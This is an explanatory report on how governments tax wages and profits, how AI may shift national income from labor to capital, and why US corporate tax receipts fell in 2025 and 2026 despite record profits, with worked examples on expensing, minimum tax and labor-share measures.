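# Tax revenue from corporate profits and the effect of AI on public budgets

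## What governments tax and how much each tax raises

Almost every government taxes company profits, but most rich countries raise far less from profits than from wages. AI systems can now do a growing range of paid work. If companies spend less on staff and keep more as profit, these countries may collect less tax from the same output. How much less depends on what each country taxes and at what rates.

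A country's national income is everything its residents earn in a year from producing goods and services. It roughly equals gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, minus the value lost as buildings and machines wear out. Economists split national income into labor income, which is wages, salaries and benefits such as employer-paid health insurance, and capital income, which is the profits, dividends, interest and rent people receive for owning businesses and assets. The labor share is the fraction that goes to workers. For example, if a bakery sells $500,000 of bread a year and spends $200,000 on flour, power and other supplies, it adds $300,000 of value. If $200,000 of that goes to the staff and $100,000 to the landlord, the bank and the owner, the bakery's labor share is two-thirds.

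If the owner also works behind the counter, some of her profit is really pay for her work, and statisticians have to guess how much. National income excludes capital gains, which are increases in the value of shares or property, because a higher price is not new production. But tax authorities treat a gain as income, normally when the owner sells the asset (which economists call "realization"), so this report counts capital gains as capital income.

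The US figures come from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan budget forecaster. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), published in February, put wages and salaries at 42.0 percent of GDP in 2026 and domestic corporate profits at 11.1 percent. The wage figure is lower than labor's share of national income because it omits benefits and employers' payroll contributions, and because GDP is larger than national income. CBO expected wages to stay at about 42 percent of GDP into the 2030s and profits to fall to 10.0 percent. Its forecast therefore contains no shift from wages to profits, although many economists think labor's share has already fallen in recent decades.

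### The main taxes

The personal income tax applies to most of an individual's income. In the United States, that includes wages, interest, pensions, dividends, realized capital gains and the profits of businesses that do not pay corporate tax. Federal rates rise with income from 10 to 37 percent, though dividends and long-term capital gains are mostly taxed at lower rates.

Payroll taxes fall on wages alone, and governments usually earmark them for pensions and health insurance. Many countries call them social contributions. American employers and workers each pay 7.65 percent of wages up to a ceiling ($184,500 in 2026), and above it the Medicare part, 1.45 percent each, continues. Most of the money has one destination. Of the $1,748 billion that these taxes and some smaller contributions raised in fiscal 2025, $1,284 billion was Social Security revenue, according to the White House's *Governmental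 Receipts*, a chapter of the president's budget. (The US fiscal year runs from October to September.)

The corporate income tax takes a share of a company's profit after deductions. The US federal rate is 21 percent. Sole proprietorships, partnerships and S corporations, a large class of closely held companies, owe no federal tax on their profits, with minor exceptions. Their owners report the profits on their personal returns instead. The 2025 tax law made permanent a 20 percent deduction for much of this income, so $100 of qualifying profit is taxed as $80.

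Governments can tax corporate profit twice, first when the corporation earns it and again when shareholders receive it as dividends or as capital gains from selling shares. American budget tables include the second tax in individual income tax revenue instead of listing it separately, which is one reason that revenue figure is easy to misread.

Taxes on spending come in two main forms. A retail sales tax, which 45 US states levy, applies when the shop sells to the customer. Governments collect a value-added tax (VAT) at every stage of production and refund businesses the tax on their purchases. Suppose the VAT rate is 20 percent and a carpenter buys $40 of wood to make a table that she sells for $100, both before tax. The timber merchant adds $8 of tax to the price of the wood and sends it to the government. The carpenter adds $20 to the price of the table, subtracts the $8 she has already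 paid, and sends the government the remaining $12. The government receives $20 in total, all of it paid by the customer.

Property taxes are based on the value of land and buildings, regardless of how much income the property earns. In the United States, most of the revenue goes to local governments and schools.

### The mix in the United States and elsewhere

CBO's February figures show how heavily the federal government relies on the first two of these taxes.

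| Federal revenue | Average 1976–2025 (% of GDP) | 2025 actual (% of GDP) | 2026 projected (% of GDP) | 2025 actual ($ billion) | Share of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 8.0 | 8.7 | 8.6 | 2,656 | 51% |
| Payroll taxes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 1,748 | 33% |
| Corporate income taxes | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 452 | 9% |
| Customs duties | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 195 | 4% |
| Other | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 183 | 3% |
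| Total | 17.3 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 5,235 | 100% |

Total U.S. federal revenue has barely changed as a share of GDP in half a century, but the part that comes from corporate tax has shrunk. The Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 President's Budget in Historical Context* puts corporate tax revenue at 3.5 percent of GDP in 1962 and an estimated 1.2 percent in 2026. Corporate tax receipts in dollars have fallen again in the past two years.

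The table's projection for customs duties in fiscal 2026 was too high. CBO expected $418 billion, but the Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs and the government refunded $145 billion. Net tariff income was about $173 billion, according to Treasury results reported in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). That is roughly 0.5 percent of GDP on CBO's estimate, compared with the 1.3 percent forecast. Total receipts were $5.40 trillion, a record in dollars but below the $5.60 trillion CBO had projected. Tariffs fell about $245 billion short, which is more than the shortfall in total receipts, so the other revenue sources together must have exceeded the forecast by roughly $50 billion.

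Comparisons with other countries have to include state and local taxes, such as sales and property taxes in the United States. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, compiles figures on that basis. In the early 2020s, its members collected an average of about a third of GDP in tax, and the United States collected about a quarter. Social contributions supplied about a quarter of the average member's tax revenue, VAT about a fifth and corporate tax about 12 percent. The United States is the only member without a VAT. Consumption taxes matter there mainly at the state level, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), an article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group.

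Countries rely on very different mixes of taxes, which averages don't show. Germany raises well over a third of its tax revenue from social contributions and depends more on payrolls than the United States does. Denmark collects almost no social contributions and pays for its welfare state largely with personal income tax and VAT. In Ireland, where many American technology and drug companies book profits, corporate tax brings in more than a fifth of all tax revenue. A large shift of income from wages to profits would affect these three budgets quite differently, even if it were the same size in each country.

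### How much federal revenue comes from wages

Individual income taxes ($2,656 billion) and payroll taxes ($1,748 billion) together supplied 84 percent of the federal government's $5,235 billion in revenue in 2025. The share was also 84 percent in 2024, based on dollar figures in the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (2026), even though corporate receipts fell and customs receipts more than doubled between the two years. Because the individual income tax also falls on capital, this share is an imperfect measure of how much the federal government depends on workers, though people often quote it as one. The tax applies to a software founder's gains from selling shares and a law partner's share of the firm's profits, as well as to a nurse's salary.

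Korinek and Lockwood attribute about a fifth of individual income tax revenue to business and investment income, and the rest to wages and retirement income. In their 2023 figures, individual income taxes were about 49 percent of federal revenue and payroll taxes about 36 percent. Four-fifths of 49 is about 39, and adding 36 gives 75, so they say that about three quarters of federal revenue comes from labor. The same split applied to 2025 receipts gives 74 percent.

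The true figure may be a bit lower. The four-fifths estimate counts all retirement income as labor income, though part of it is the return on decades of investment rather than postponed wages. The split also dates from 2023, and business and investment income may have grown faster than pay since then. Employers withhold tax from paychecks, while business owners and investors mostly pay in installments or when they file. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) shows that withheld taxes were up 3 percent in the first seven months of fiscal 2026, while the remaining individual and payroll taxes, after refunds, were up 11 percent.

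The same table allows a rough check on labor's share of federal revenue. Withheld taxes, an imperfect proxy for tax on wages, were 67 percent of all federal receipts in those seven months. The period includes the April filing deadline, when investors settle their bills, which lowers the withheld share. So do the payroll taxes that the self-employed pay without withholding. Refunds raise it, because many go to employees who had too much withheld, yet CBO subtracts them from the other line. Still, the figure is close to the estimated labor share. If the business and investment part of the individual income tax were a quarter instead of a fifth, the labor share of 2025 federal revenue would be 71 percent. A reasonable estimate is 70 to 75 percent, with the uncertainty mostly about pensions and the stock market.

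Taxes on capital raise more than corporate tax receipts alone suggest. The fifth of the individual income tax that falls on capital comes to about $530 billion, more than the $452 billion that the corporate tax raised in 2025. An estimate of what AI profits could add to the budget has to include both taxes.

### Rates in the law and rates in practice

The statutory tax rate is the one written in the law. The effective tax rate is the tax paid divided by the income it falls on. It is usually lower than the statutory rate because the law lets taxpayers deduct some items from their income before the statutory rate applies.

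For example, a company might earn $100 a year before counting the cost of its one machine, which costs $40 and lasts four years. Its accounts spread that cost at $10 a year, so they show a profit of $90. US tax law lets the company deduct the entire $40 in the year it buys the machine, which is called expensing. Its taxable income that year is $60, and at 21 percent it owes $12.60, an effective rate of 14 percent on its $90 profit.

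In each of the next three years the company has nothing left to deduct, so it pays $21 on the same $90, an effective rate of about 23 percent. Over the four years it pays $75.60 on $360 of profit, or 21 percent. Expensing delays the tax but does not reduce the total. However, a company that buys more machines every year gets new deductions each time, so its effective rate can stay below 21 percent as long as its investment keeps growing.

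CBO projects corporate tax revenue of 1.3 percent of GDP and domestic corporate profits of 11.1 percent of GDP, which implies a crude effective rate of about 12 percent for the corporate sector as a whole. This understates the rate ordinary corporations pay, because the profit figure includes S corporations, whose owners pay tax on the profits through their personal returns.

Households' average federal income tax rate is also well below the top statutory rate. It was 12.6 percent for 2025, according to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) release in Newsroom America's *IRS Reports Record $5.6 Trillion in Collections and Faster Refunds* (2026), while statutory rates ranged from 10 to 37 percent. One reason is the standard deduction, which exempted the first $15,750 of a single person's income that year. Another is that each higher rate applies only to income above its threshold. The average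 covers only returns the IRS received by mid-July, and people with large and complicated incomes often file in the autumn, so the final number may be higher. It also leaves out payroll taxes, which are larger than income tax for many workers on modest pay.

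## How the gains from AI divide into profits, wages and lower prices

Wages and profits face different taxes, so the tax revenue from AI depends on who receives the income it creates. When software takes over part of a job, the money saved can go to the company's owners, its remaining staff or its customers. Economists usually analyze this split with a task model of automation, in which production consists of many tasks and firms assign each one to a person or a machine, whichever costs less.

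### What happens when a machine takes over a task

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models European economies in which machines can do some tasks and only people can do the rest. AI increases the number of tasks machines can do. In the model, when a task gets cheaper, firms buy just enough more of it that they still spend the same amount on every task. Capital's share of income therefore equals the share of tasks that machines do, and labor receives the rest.

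Suppose an insurer handles a claim in 20 steps and spends $5 on each. Staff do 12 steps and computers do 8, so $60 of the $100 goes to workers and $40 to the owners of the machines. An AI system then takes over one of the staff's steps for $4, a saving of 20 percent, which is the starting figure Bastani and colleagues assume. The claim now costs $99, of which staff receive $55, so the labor share has fallen from 60 percent to just under 56. If the insurer then uses the cheaper step more, say by checking claims for fraud more often, and its spending on that step returns to $5, the labor share falls to 55 percent.

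To find the effect on wages, suppose every business is like the insurer. Machines do a share *I* of the tasks at a cost of *c* per task, and workers do the rest at a wage of *W* per task. Everything is measured in units of the final product, so its price is 1. Competition holds that price down to cost, so *c*^*I* × *W*^(1−*I*) = 1, which rearranges to *W* = (1/*c*)^(*I*/(1−*I*)).

When machines do 40 percent of tasks at a 20 percent saving, the machine cost of a task, *c*, is 0.875 and the wage, *W*, is 1.093. If machines take on 45 percent of tasks and *c* stays the same, *W* rises about 2 percent, to 1.116. Output per worker rises by 11 percent and the income of machine owners by about a quarter. Output grows far more than the cost saving of about 1 percent suggests because firms buy many more machines, and much of the new output goes to pay for them.

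That result assumes that investors will supply any number of machines at the same price. If the stock of machines cannot grow, the same 5-point shift cuts wages by nearly 8 percent and raises output by less than 1 percent, because firms spread the same machines over more tasks and crowd their workers into fewer. Bastani and colleagues also find that wages rise in the main version of their model but fall when they hold the capital stock fixed. Wages are therefore probably more at risk while chips and electricity are scarce than after supply catches up.

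The model also assumes that every displaced worker finds another task, that adopting AI costs nothing and, most importantly for taxes on profit, that no company has market power.

### Who keeps the saving

The $4 that the insurer pays for the automated step has to cover electricity, wear on the equipment and a return to the investors who financed it. The normal return is the return just large enough to persuade them to invest. If the insurer still charges customers $100 for something that now costs $99, the extra $1 is economic rent, which is profit beyond what was needed to attract the investment. In a perfectly competitive model, this rent does not exist.

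The $1 goes to whoever has the bargaining power. An insurer that adopts AI before its rivals can keep the $1 until they catch up. If only one developer sells an AI system that can do the step, it can charge the insurer $4.95 instead of $4 and take nearly all of the saving. If several developers compete to sell similar systems and several insurers compete for customers, the price of handling a claim falls toward $99.

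Open-weight models strengthen that competition. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. Companies can't charge much more than the cost of computing for a task that a freely downloadable model does well enough, but a company can still charge more for tasks that only its model can do. The research organization RAND has simulated both extremes, monopoly pricing and pricing at cost.

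Governments don't directly tax the gain customers get from lower prices. A customer who saves $1 is better off, but the saving doesn't appear on anyone's payslip, company accounts or tax return. If she spends the dollar on something else, the government taxes that purchase and the income it creates, but total spending in dollars is no higher than before. Tax revenue in dollars therefore stays roughly flat while living standards rise. Lower prices also let the government buy more with each dollar, which offsets part of the loss to the budget.

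### What has happened to labor's share

The most widely quoted US figure for workers' share of output comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release that gives pay and benefits as a percentage of business output outside farming. This share averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s and 61.7 percent in the 1990s (Scheid, 2026, *Labor share of economic growth hits new low*). In the third quarter of 2025 it fell to 53.8 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947*).

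Labor's share of income was lower still in 2026. The newsletter Popular Information gives 53.7 percent for the first quarter and 52.8 percent for the second, compared with 63.9 percent in early 2000. In the third quarter, the share was 1.6 percent (a little under one percentage point) lower than a year earlier, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The Bureau of Labor Statistics often revises these numbers, and its first estimate for early 2026 was 54.1 percent.

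Pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income (GDP measured by adding up incomes instead of spending) in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures for the whole economy reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The article reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. Fortune (2026) put the share at 51.4 percent a year earlier and 58 percent in 1980.

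Corporate profits rose from 6 percent of gross domestic income in 1980 to nearly 12 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune. The share reached 12.1 percent in early 2026, the highest since 1950, according to *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar* (2026), a report by the socialist news site WSWS on calculations by the Wall Street Journal's Greg Ip. Profits then rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, both at annual rates, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

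Estimates of profit after tax differ more. *Record corporate profits* (Estrada, 2026) reports an analysis by Fortune's Shawn Tully that puts it at 13.37 percent of GDP in the third quarter, about double the 6 to 7 percent that was normal from 1945 to 2003. The economist Dean Baker, in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (2026), gets 12.2 percent for the same quarter and 5.8 percent for 2000. Tully and Baker probably use different versions of the Commerce Department's profit series, which come with and without adjustments for inventories and depreciation. Both call the latest figure a record.

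### Why the measures disagree

The three main measures of the US labor share differ in what they count as pay and what they divide it by.

| Measure | Work of the self-employed | Cost of replacing worn-out equipment | 2026 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share of nonfarm business output | Included, at an estimated wage | Part of output | 52.8% (second quarter) |
| Employee pay as a share of gross domestic income | Left out | Part of income | 49.6% (third quarter) |
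| Employee pay as a share of national income | Left out | Subtracted | 54.7% (second quarter) |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector, which may be too much for a struggling shopkeeper and too little for a surgeon who owns her practice. The bureau also leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and households, which together with farming make up about a quarter of GDP. Government pays out most of its value added as wages, while housing generates rent and hardly any wages, so leaving out government lowers the measured labor share and leaving out housing raises it.

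Depreciation explains most of the gap between the bottom two rows. The share is higher when measured against national income, which excludes the money companies need to replace worn-out equipment. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, took the 54.7 percent figure from an analysis by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, which called it the lowest on record.

The difference between labor's gross and net shares matters more as companies buy AI chips, which lose their value quickly. If a company with $100 of value added pays its workers $50 and spends $15 replacing equipment, labor's gross share is 50 percent and its net share, measured against the remaining $85, is 59 percent. If the company switches to equipment that wears out faster, spends $20 on replacement and cuts pay to $47, the gross share falls to 47 percent but the net share stays at 59 percent. The owners' profit also falls,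 from $35 to $33.

When wages make up a smaller share of income, the difference can go to rent or taxes instead of profits. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, compares how fast different kinds of income grew between early 2015 and early 2026. Wages and salaries rose 68 percent, taxes on production and imports 87 percent, and rental income, which includes the rent homeowners notionally pay themselves, 92 percent. After-tax profits are a large category and rose faster than any of these, by 113 percent, so rent and taxes explain only part of the shift away from wages.

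Long adds that companies kept most of the extra profit for investment. Retained profit grew 168 percent, while dividends and interest together grew 52 percent. This matters for taxes because shareholders owe no dividend tax on money a company keeps, but it is a weaker argument about who gains, since retained profit still belongs to the shareholders.

The bureau's measure of labor's share was fairly steady until about 2000 and has since fallen 11 points. Another ITIF article, *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, calls the share "relatively stable" because it mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, but the article's own figure for 2023 is 57 percent, the bottom of that range. The article also averages the decline over 73 years, which makes it look slower than it has been in this century.

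### How much of the fall is due to AI

Most of the decline in labor's share of US income happened before companies used generative AI. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis found that in 2022 the share was already at its lowest since the Great Depression, according to an abstract quoted in *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay* (Jayakumar, 2026). ChatGPT came out at the end of that year. The bureau's measure averaged 55.5 percent from the start of 2020 to mid-2026. The second-quarter reading was 2.7 points below that average and 11.1 points below the level in early 2000. Even if AI had caused all of that 2.7-point drop, it would account for only about a quarter of the decline since 2000.

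Economists have other explanations for the long decline. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, lists weaker unions and globalization, and Baker adds market concentration, longer patent and copyright monopolies and lower corporate taxes. In June 2026, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared the fall since the pandemic with those around earlier recessions. Scheid reports that they found a similar pattern, with the share falling within industries across the economy. If AI were the main cause, the fall would probably be concentrated in office-based industries such as software and finance, where companies have adopted it fastest. These findings make AI an unlikely explanation for most of the fall, though they don't rule out a growing effect.

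Prices also played a large part in the latest drop in labor's share. The share falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than the value of what an hour of work produces, and that value rises with prices as well as productivity. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly compensation in the business sector rose 3.5 percent, productivity rose 2.1 percent and the prices businesses received for their value added rose 4.7 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Prices therefore did more than productivity to reduce the share, though later revisions nearly halved the estimated fall over that year. Some of the price rise probably came from energy, since Tully attributes part of the profit surge to a windfall from the Iran war. But AI has raised some prices too, including those of Nvidia's chips.

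The evidence that AI is already reducing workers' share of income is mostly economists' opinion rather than measurement. Scheid calls AI a leading contributor to the decline since the pandemic, and quotes Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, who said companies were investing heavily in AI and the returns were going largely to shareholders. Raymond Robertson, a labor economist at Texas A&M University, told Rogelberg that automation was replacing workers. Economists at Morgan Stanley, however, suspected that the productivity surge was cyclical or came from a habit companies had kept from the pandemic. Oxford Economics thought some firms were blaming AI for layoffs that resulted from overhiring.

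Those doubts date from January 2026, and productivity growth has been uneven since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at annual rates of 0.8 percent in the first quarter and 1.4 percent in the second, both below the long-term average of 2.1 percent. In the third quarter it jumped to 3.6 percent while labor cost per unit of output fell 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Either AI or a cyclical upswing could have caused the jump, and one strong quarter is not enough to tell which. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) quotes Michael Feroli of JPMorgan, who found that the return on capital in nonfinancial companies jumped to a higher level around the pandemic. That timing fits weaker bargaining power for workers better than AI.

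Some economists expect displaced workers to find new jobs, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong of Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate a quarter of all work hours but would displace only 6 to 7 percent of jobs over the whole adoption period, adding about a million people to unemployment at the peak. ITIF relies on the same pattern to argue that labor's share of income, and with it the tax base, will hold up.

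That argument addresses unemployment better than it addresses the fall in labor's share of income. In the task model, the share falls even though everyone stays employed. Something similar happened over the year to mid-2026, when hours worked in nonfarm businesses rose 0.2 percent and labor's share dropped. For the share to recover, the economy has to create new tasks that people do better than machines. It often did so in the past, but judging by the past 25 years, it no longer seems to do so fast enough to offset the losses.

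### Where AI profits arise

AI can raise the profit share without replacing workers, because the companies that sell AI equipment earn large profits while their customers are still working out how to use it. So far, this effect seems larger than that of replacing workers. Tully dates the recent profit surge to mid-2025 and attributes it to the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla), to software and memory suppliers that gained from AI investment, and to energy companies.

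Baker's industry figures point the same way, though they start in 2019 and cover much besides AI. By the second quarter of 2026, profits had risen 303 percent in computers and electronic products and 270 percent in the information industry, which includes software and search. GDP grew 53.5 percent in dollar terms over the same period. But profits also rose 590 percent in fossil fuels and 292 percent in chemicals, which are largely drugs.

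The insurer's $4 payment shows how profits can be concentrated in one part of the supply chain. Suppose the payment goes to an AI developer, which pays a cloud company $4.50 for the computing behind the step and loses 50 cents. The cloud company spends $3.50 on chips, power and buildings and makes a $1 profit. Of that $3.50, $2 goes to a chip maker whose costs are 80 cents, so it makes $1.20. The chip maker and the cloud company together report $2.20 of taxable profit, while the developer reports a loss. The insurer's customers are getting the step for less than it costs to provide, and the developer's investors are paying the difference.

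OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of about $3.7 billion, and its rival Anthropic also lost billions that year. Both companies' revenue has since grown many times over, but so has their spending on computing.

The chip makers' margins may not last, because Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet are designing their own chips to avoid paying Nvidia's prices. Tully expects such competition, along with pressure from workers for higher pay, to bring the profit share down eventually. Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics disagrees, arguing that weaker bargaining power for workers, dominant "superstar" companies, lower corporate taxes and cheaper debt have raised the profit share for good. Market strategists expect profits to grow another 25 percent by the end of 2027, which would take them to about 15.7 percent of GDP on Tully's measure.

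## How company profits become corporate tax, and why US receipts fell in 2026

US corporate profits are at or near a record share of the economy, yet federal corporate tax receipts fell 15 percent in fiscal 2025 and about 25 percent in 2026. Companies owe tax on taxable income, which can be much smaller than the profit they report to shareholders. The gap between the two has grown partly because the companies building AI data centers, which are among the most profitable in the country, can now deduct the full cost of their servers in the year they buy them.

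### From sales to the tax bill

A large American company calculates its profit twice. Its published accounts follow the rules of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which are meant to match each cost to the years in which the company benefits from it. Its tax return follows rules set by Congress, which often let the company deduct the same cost earlier or in a different amount. The table shows how the tax bill is calculated from sales for an invented cloud company that operates only in the United States.

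| Step | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Sales | 100.0 |
| Costs in the published accounts | −70.0 |
| **Reported profit before tax** | **30.0** |
| Extra deduction for servers | −10.0 |
| Research costs left over from earlier years | −3.0 |
| Extra deduction for stock awards | −4.0 |
| Loss carried forward from 2019 | −3.0 |
| **Taxable income** | **10.0** |
| Tax at 21 percent | 2.1 |
| Top-up from the minimum tax | +0.9 |
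| Research credit | −1.0 |
| **Tax owed for the year** | **2.0** |

The $70 billion of costs consists of $35 billion for wages, power and other running costs, $15 billion for research, $10 billion for depreciation, $8 billion for stock awards and $2 billion for interest.

Depreciation is the yearly charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. The company's accounts show $10 billion of depreciation this year. On its tax return, the company deducts all $20 billion it spent on servers this year, so its taxable income is $10 billion lower than the profit in its accounts. It has nothing left to deduct for its older servers because it deducted their full cost when it bought them.

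Research costs are mostly salaries, and the accounts count them as the company pays them. Tax law did the same until 2022, when a delayed provision of the 2017 tax law forced companies to spread the cost of domestic research over several years. The 2025 law brought back the immediate deduction and let companies deduct the remaining costs from earlier years over one or two years, according to York's article for the Tax Foundation, *Here's Why Corporate Taxes May Appear Lower After the OBBBA*. (The Tax Foundation is a think tank that favors lower taxes on investment, and OBBBA stands for One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 law.) Many companies have therefore been deducting current research costs and part of the backlog at the same time. The cloud company's backlog is worth $3 billion this year.

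Both sets of rules let a company deduct interest, but Congress caps the net amount at 30 percent of earnings. The 2025 law measures those earnings before depreciation instead of after it, which greatly raises the limit for companies that buy a lot of equipment. A company that earns $50 billion before depreciation and expenses $40 billion of servers can now deduct up to $15 billion of interest, compared with $3 billion under the old measure. The cloud company's $2 billion of interest is well below its limit.

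Technology companies pay much of their staff's salary in shares. The accounts record an award at its value on the day the company grants it, while the tax return uses the value on the day the employee receives the shares. If the share price rises by half between those days, a company that recorded an $8 billion cost deducts $12 billion. The employees owe income tax on the same $12 billion.

A company that loses money can carry the loss forward and use it to offset up to 80 percent of its taxable income in a later year. An AI developer that had lost $20 billion and then began earning $10 billion a year would pay tax on only $2 billion in each of its first two profitable years.

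A credit reduces the tax itself, so a dollar of credit saves a company a dollar, compared with 21 cents for a dollar of deductions. The main credit for technology companies is for research spending. Congress limits such credits to roughly three-quarters of a year's tax, and companies can use any excess credits in other years.

The corporate alternative minimum tax, which Congress created in 2022, applies to companies with average profits above $1 billion a year. They must pay at least 15 percent of an adjusted version of their reported profit. The adjustment allows the same faster depreciation as the tax return, so the minimum tax does not cancel expensing. For the cloud company, 15 percent of $20 billion is $3 billion, which is $0.9 billion more than its regular tax. The company pays the difference now and can credit it against regular tax in later years.

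The company ends up owing $2 billion, or 6.7 percent of its reported profit, which accountants call its "current" tax. Its accounts would show a tax cost of about $4.5 billion, or 15 percent, because they add deferred tax, which is mainly tax that the company has put off by taking deductions early. The cash a company pays in a given year can differ from both figures, since it may include refunds or late payments for earlier years. Newspaper articles about low corporate tax rates use all three measures, so the rates in different articles may not be comparable.

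### What expensing does when purchases keep growing

Suppose a firm buys servers that last five years, spending $10 billion in the first year, $15 billion in the second and $22.5 billion in each year after that. The table compares its tax under expensing with its tax if it deducts a fifth of the price each year for five years.

| Year | Servers bought and expensed ($ billion) | Deduction if spread evenly ($ billion) | Tax lower by ($ billion) |
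|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 9.5 | 2.73 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 14.0 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 18.5 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 22.5 | 21.0 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0 |

In year 3, for example, the firm deducts $22.5 billion instead of $9.5 billion, which lowers that year's tax by $2.73 billion, or 21 percent of the $13 billion difference. The two deductions become equal in year 7, four years after spending stops growing. By then the firm has put off $9.45 billion of tax, which it does not pay back as long as it keeps buying $22.5 billion of servers a year. At an interest rate of 4 percent, the government pays about $380 million a year to borrow that amount.

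If the firm stopped buying servers after year 3, it would have no deductions left, so it would pay back the whole $6.51 billion it had saved over the next four years. If it instead kept raising its purchases by half each year, its annual saving would grow to $3.7 billion in year 4 and $5.1 billion in year 5.

The example overstates the effect of the 2025 law because the old rules were already more generous than equal yearly deductions. Before the law passed, a company buying servers in early 2025 could deduct 40 percent of the price at once and the rest over six tax years, for a total of about 52 percent in the first year. Compared with those rules, expensing the $10 billion purchase in year 1 lowers that year's tax by about $1 billion instead of $1.68 billion. But the 40 percent was due to drop to 20 percent in 2026 and to zero in 2027, so the law's effect grows over time.

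### Why expensing spares the normal return and not the rent

Suppose the normal return, the minimum that investors will accept, is 7 percent a year. A profitable company pays $100 for a server that brings in $107 a year later and is then worthless. If the company could deduct the $100 only in the second year, it would owe 21 percent of its $7 profit, or $1.47, and its return would fall from 7 percent to about 5.5 percent. Some investments that were worth making before tax would no longer be.

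With expensing, the company saves $21 of tax on its other profits right away, so the server costs it a net $79. A year later it owes 21 percent of the full $107, or $22.47, and keeps $84.53, which is 7 percent more than $79. In effect, the government has paid for 21 percent of the server and received 21 percent of the $107.

If the server brings in $150, the company pays $31.50 in tax, and the government earns 50 percent on the $21 it gave up. Discounted at 7 percent, the server's economic rent (its profit above the normal return) is worth $40.19 today, and the government's gain is worth $8.44, or 21 percent of that. The government also shares losses. If the server brings in only $90, the government gets back $18.90 of its $21. So if AI turns out to be very profitable for the companies that run data centers, the government will still collect a share of the excess through the corporate tax,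 and if they have overbuilt, taxpayers will have covered part of the cost.

Borrowing changes this result. Suppose the company borrows the $79 at 7 percent and the server brings in $107. The $84.53 it keeps after tax exactly repays the loan with interest, but the company can also deduct the $5.53 of interest, which saves it $1.16. A server that breaks even before tax therefore makes money after tax. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* argues that the tax code subsidizes debt-financed data centers in this way and adds to financial risk.

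Money spent on servers is also income for the companies that supply them. If a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips from an American chip maker whose costs are $4 billion, its deduction lowers its tax by $2.1 billion. The chip maker earns $6 billion and owes up to $1.26 billion in the same year, so the Treasury recovers as much as 60 percent of what it gives up. The other $4 billion goes to the chip maker's staff and suppliers, many of them abroad. Receipts from the AI boom therefore depend on chip makers as well as their customers, and on how much of the chip makers' profit the United States can tax.

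### What the 2025 law changed

York gives the Tax Foundation's estimates for the law's four main investment provisions. The estimates cover all businesses, including those whose owners pay tax on the profits through their personal returns.

| Provision | Cost in 2025 ($ billion) | Cost over ten years ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Full first-year deduction for equipment, permanent | 66.3 | 473.1 |
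| Immediate deduction for US research, and faster deduction of the backlog | 82.0 | 178.0 |
| Looser limit on interest deductions, permanent | 3.3 | 47.1 |
| Full first-year deduction for certain new buildings, temporary | 8.1 | 27.1 |
| Total | 159.7 | 725.3 |

Almost half of the ten-year cost of the research provision falls in the first year, because companies can deduct their old research costs only once. The equipment provision costs less each year as older depreciation deductions run out, but York still expects it to cost $21.5 billion in the tenth year. The building provision is for manufacturing and similar production, so it can cover a chip factory but generally not the shell of a data center. But most of the money spent on an AI data center goes to chips and other equipment, which qualify for the full deduction.

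### How far receipts fell

Corporate tax receipts were $530 billion in fiscal 2024 and $452 billion in 2025, and CBO forecast in February that they would be $404 billion in 2026. President Trump signed the tax law in July 2025, less than three months before the fiscal year ended, so it did not affect most of fiscal 2025, though companies could cut their September quarterly payment. *Well, That Was Fast* (2025), from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a liberal think tank, lists tax savings that executives had described to analysts in their latest earnings calls. AI companies do not dominate the list. AT&T expected to pay $1.5 billion to $2 billion less in 2025, and Verizon and T-Mobile about $1.5 billion less each.

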